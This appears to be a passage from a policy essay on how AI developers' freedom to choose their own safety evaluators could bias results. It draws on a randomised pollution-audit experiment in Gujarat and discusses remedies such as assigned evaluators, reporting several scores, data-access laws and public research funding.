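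The last arrangement comes closest to remedying industrial selection, because companies still fund the research but no longer choose the projects.

Recent American laws don't go this far. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law passed in September 2026 lets the state certify independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. Under certification alone, a developer could still choose the most lenient certified evaluator.

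The best evidence that assigned auditors behave differently comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. The plants had to submit yearly pollution audits and normally hired the auditors themselves. The usual safeguards already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

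For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other experts rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' visits. In the second year, the most accurate auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The old system had produced a great deal of false reporting. For one air pollutant, 73 per cent of the readings from auditors chosen by the plants fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent of independent readings at the same plants. For assigned auditors, the figures were 39 and 14 per cent. Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, and one measure of water pollution was about half as high as at the other plants. In a separate part of the experiment, government inspectors visited plants about twice as often, but in a preliminary analysis this didn't significantly reduce pollution.

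The experiment by Duflo and colleagues shows that changing how auditors are hired and paid can succeed where professional rules have failed. It can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors randomly, because the other changes were introduced at the same time.

Auditing in Gujarat had a different problem from industrial selection. Many auditors reported figures they must have known were wrong, and a second team could expose them by measuring the same chimney. In AI safety, a lenient benchmark may lead an honest evaluator to conclude that a model is safe. A second evaluator who used the same benchmark would confirm the result. The recheck would have to use another method to detect the bias, and someone would then have to decide which method to trust.

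Random assignment should still help when evaluators are honest, because a lenient method would no longer bring in more work. But an administrator could undo this by choosing evaluators for their experience. Organisations that developers have already hired, funded or admitted to their offices will have the longest records, so the fund would reward them much as the merit-based agency rewards company-funded scientists. Ignoring experience would also be risky, since *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that few people have the expertise needed. An administrator could reserve some assignments for newer groups and pair them with experienced ones.

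The body that certifies evaluators could also narrow the range of methods they use. Kalkar and colleagues want it to make sure that evaluators follow approved methods, and it might approve only a few. Developers would then have a strong interest in which ones it chose.

Assigning evaluators also achieves little if the developer controls what they can see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. The law would have to give assigned evaluators a right to the access they need, or a developer could still weaken an evaluation by restricting access.

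### Publishing several scores and opening the data

Some differences between methods arise only after a test, when the evaluator decides how to score the results. In those cases, she can report the score under every reasonable rule, as METR did with its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If every evaluator did this, a developer would gain much less from finding one who preferred a rule that favored the developer.

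Reporting results under every reasonable scoring rule preserves the different methods and lets readers see how much the choice matters, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. A trial that recorded heartbeats for two weeks can't be rescored to show who was alive a year later. Readers may also repeat only the most striking number, as many reports did with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. And somebody must decide which scoring rules are reasonable, though a long list is harder to manipulate than a single choice.

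Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals publishing technology research require ethical approval for companies' experiments on people, as they do for academics', and check and enforce the disclosure of industry ties. A database shared between journals could record those ties, and would also give a public funder some of the information it needs for the selective policy.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' proposals on data would do more to limit a company's power to choose researchers. Governments would require companies to give outsiders access to their data, as the European Union has begun to do through its Digital Services Act. Researchers could analyse sensitive data in secure facilities, and an independent board would decide who could use the facilities. The law could also require companies to release internal research after a certain time, or at least to say which experiments they had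 run. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recognise that companies might respond by doing less research.

They also propose an international panel, similar to the UN's climate panel, to assess research on information technology. The panel could give more weight to independent studies and point out questions that nobody had funded. But if it simply counted published studies, it would reproduce whatever imbalance company money had created. Its members would also need to disclose their ties to companies, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues insist.

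Finally, they call for more public money for independent research, and warn that industry-funded researchers may have an advantage in winning it. Diluting industry funding with public money would be difficult because of the sums involved. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. The American government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. Only a small part of Meta's budget is likely to go to research on how its products affect people, but 1 per cent of that one-year budget would exceed the government's four-year total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the government has since been cutting or ending such grants.
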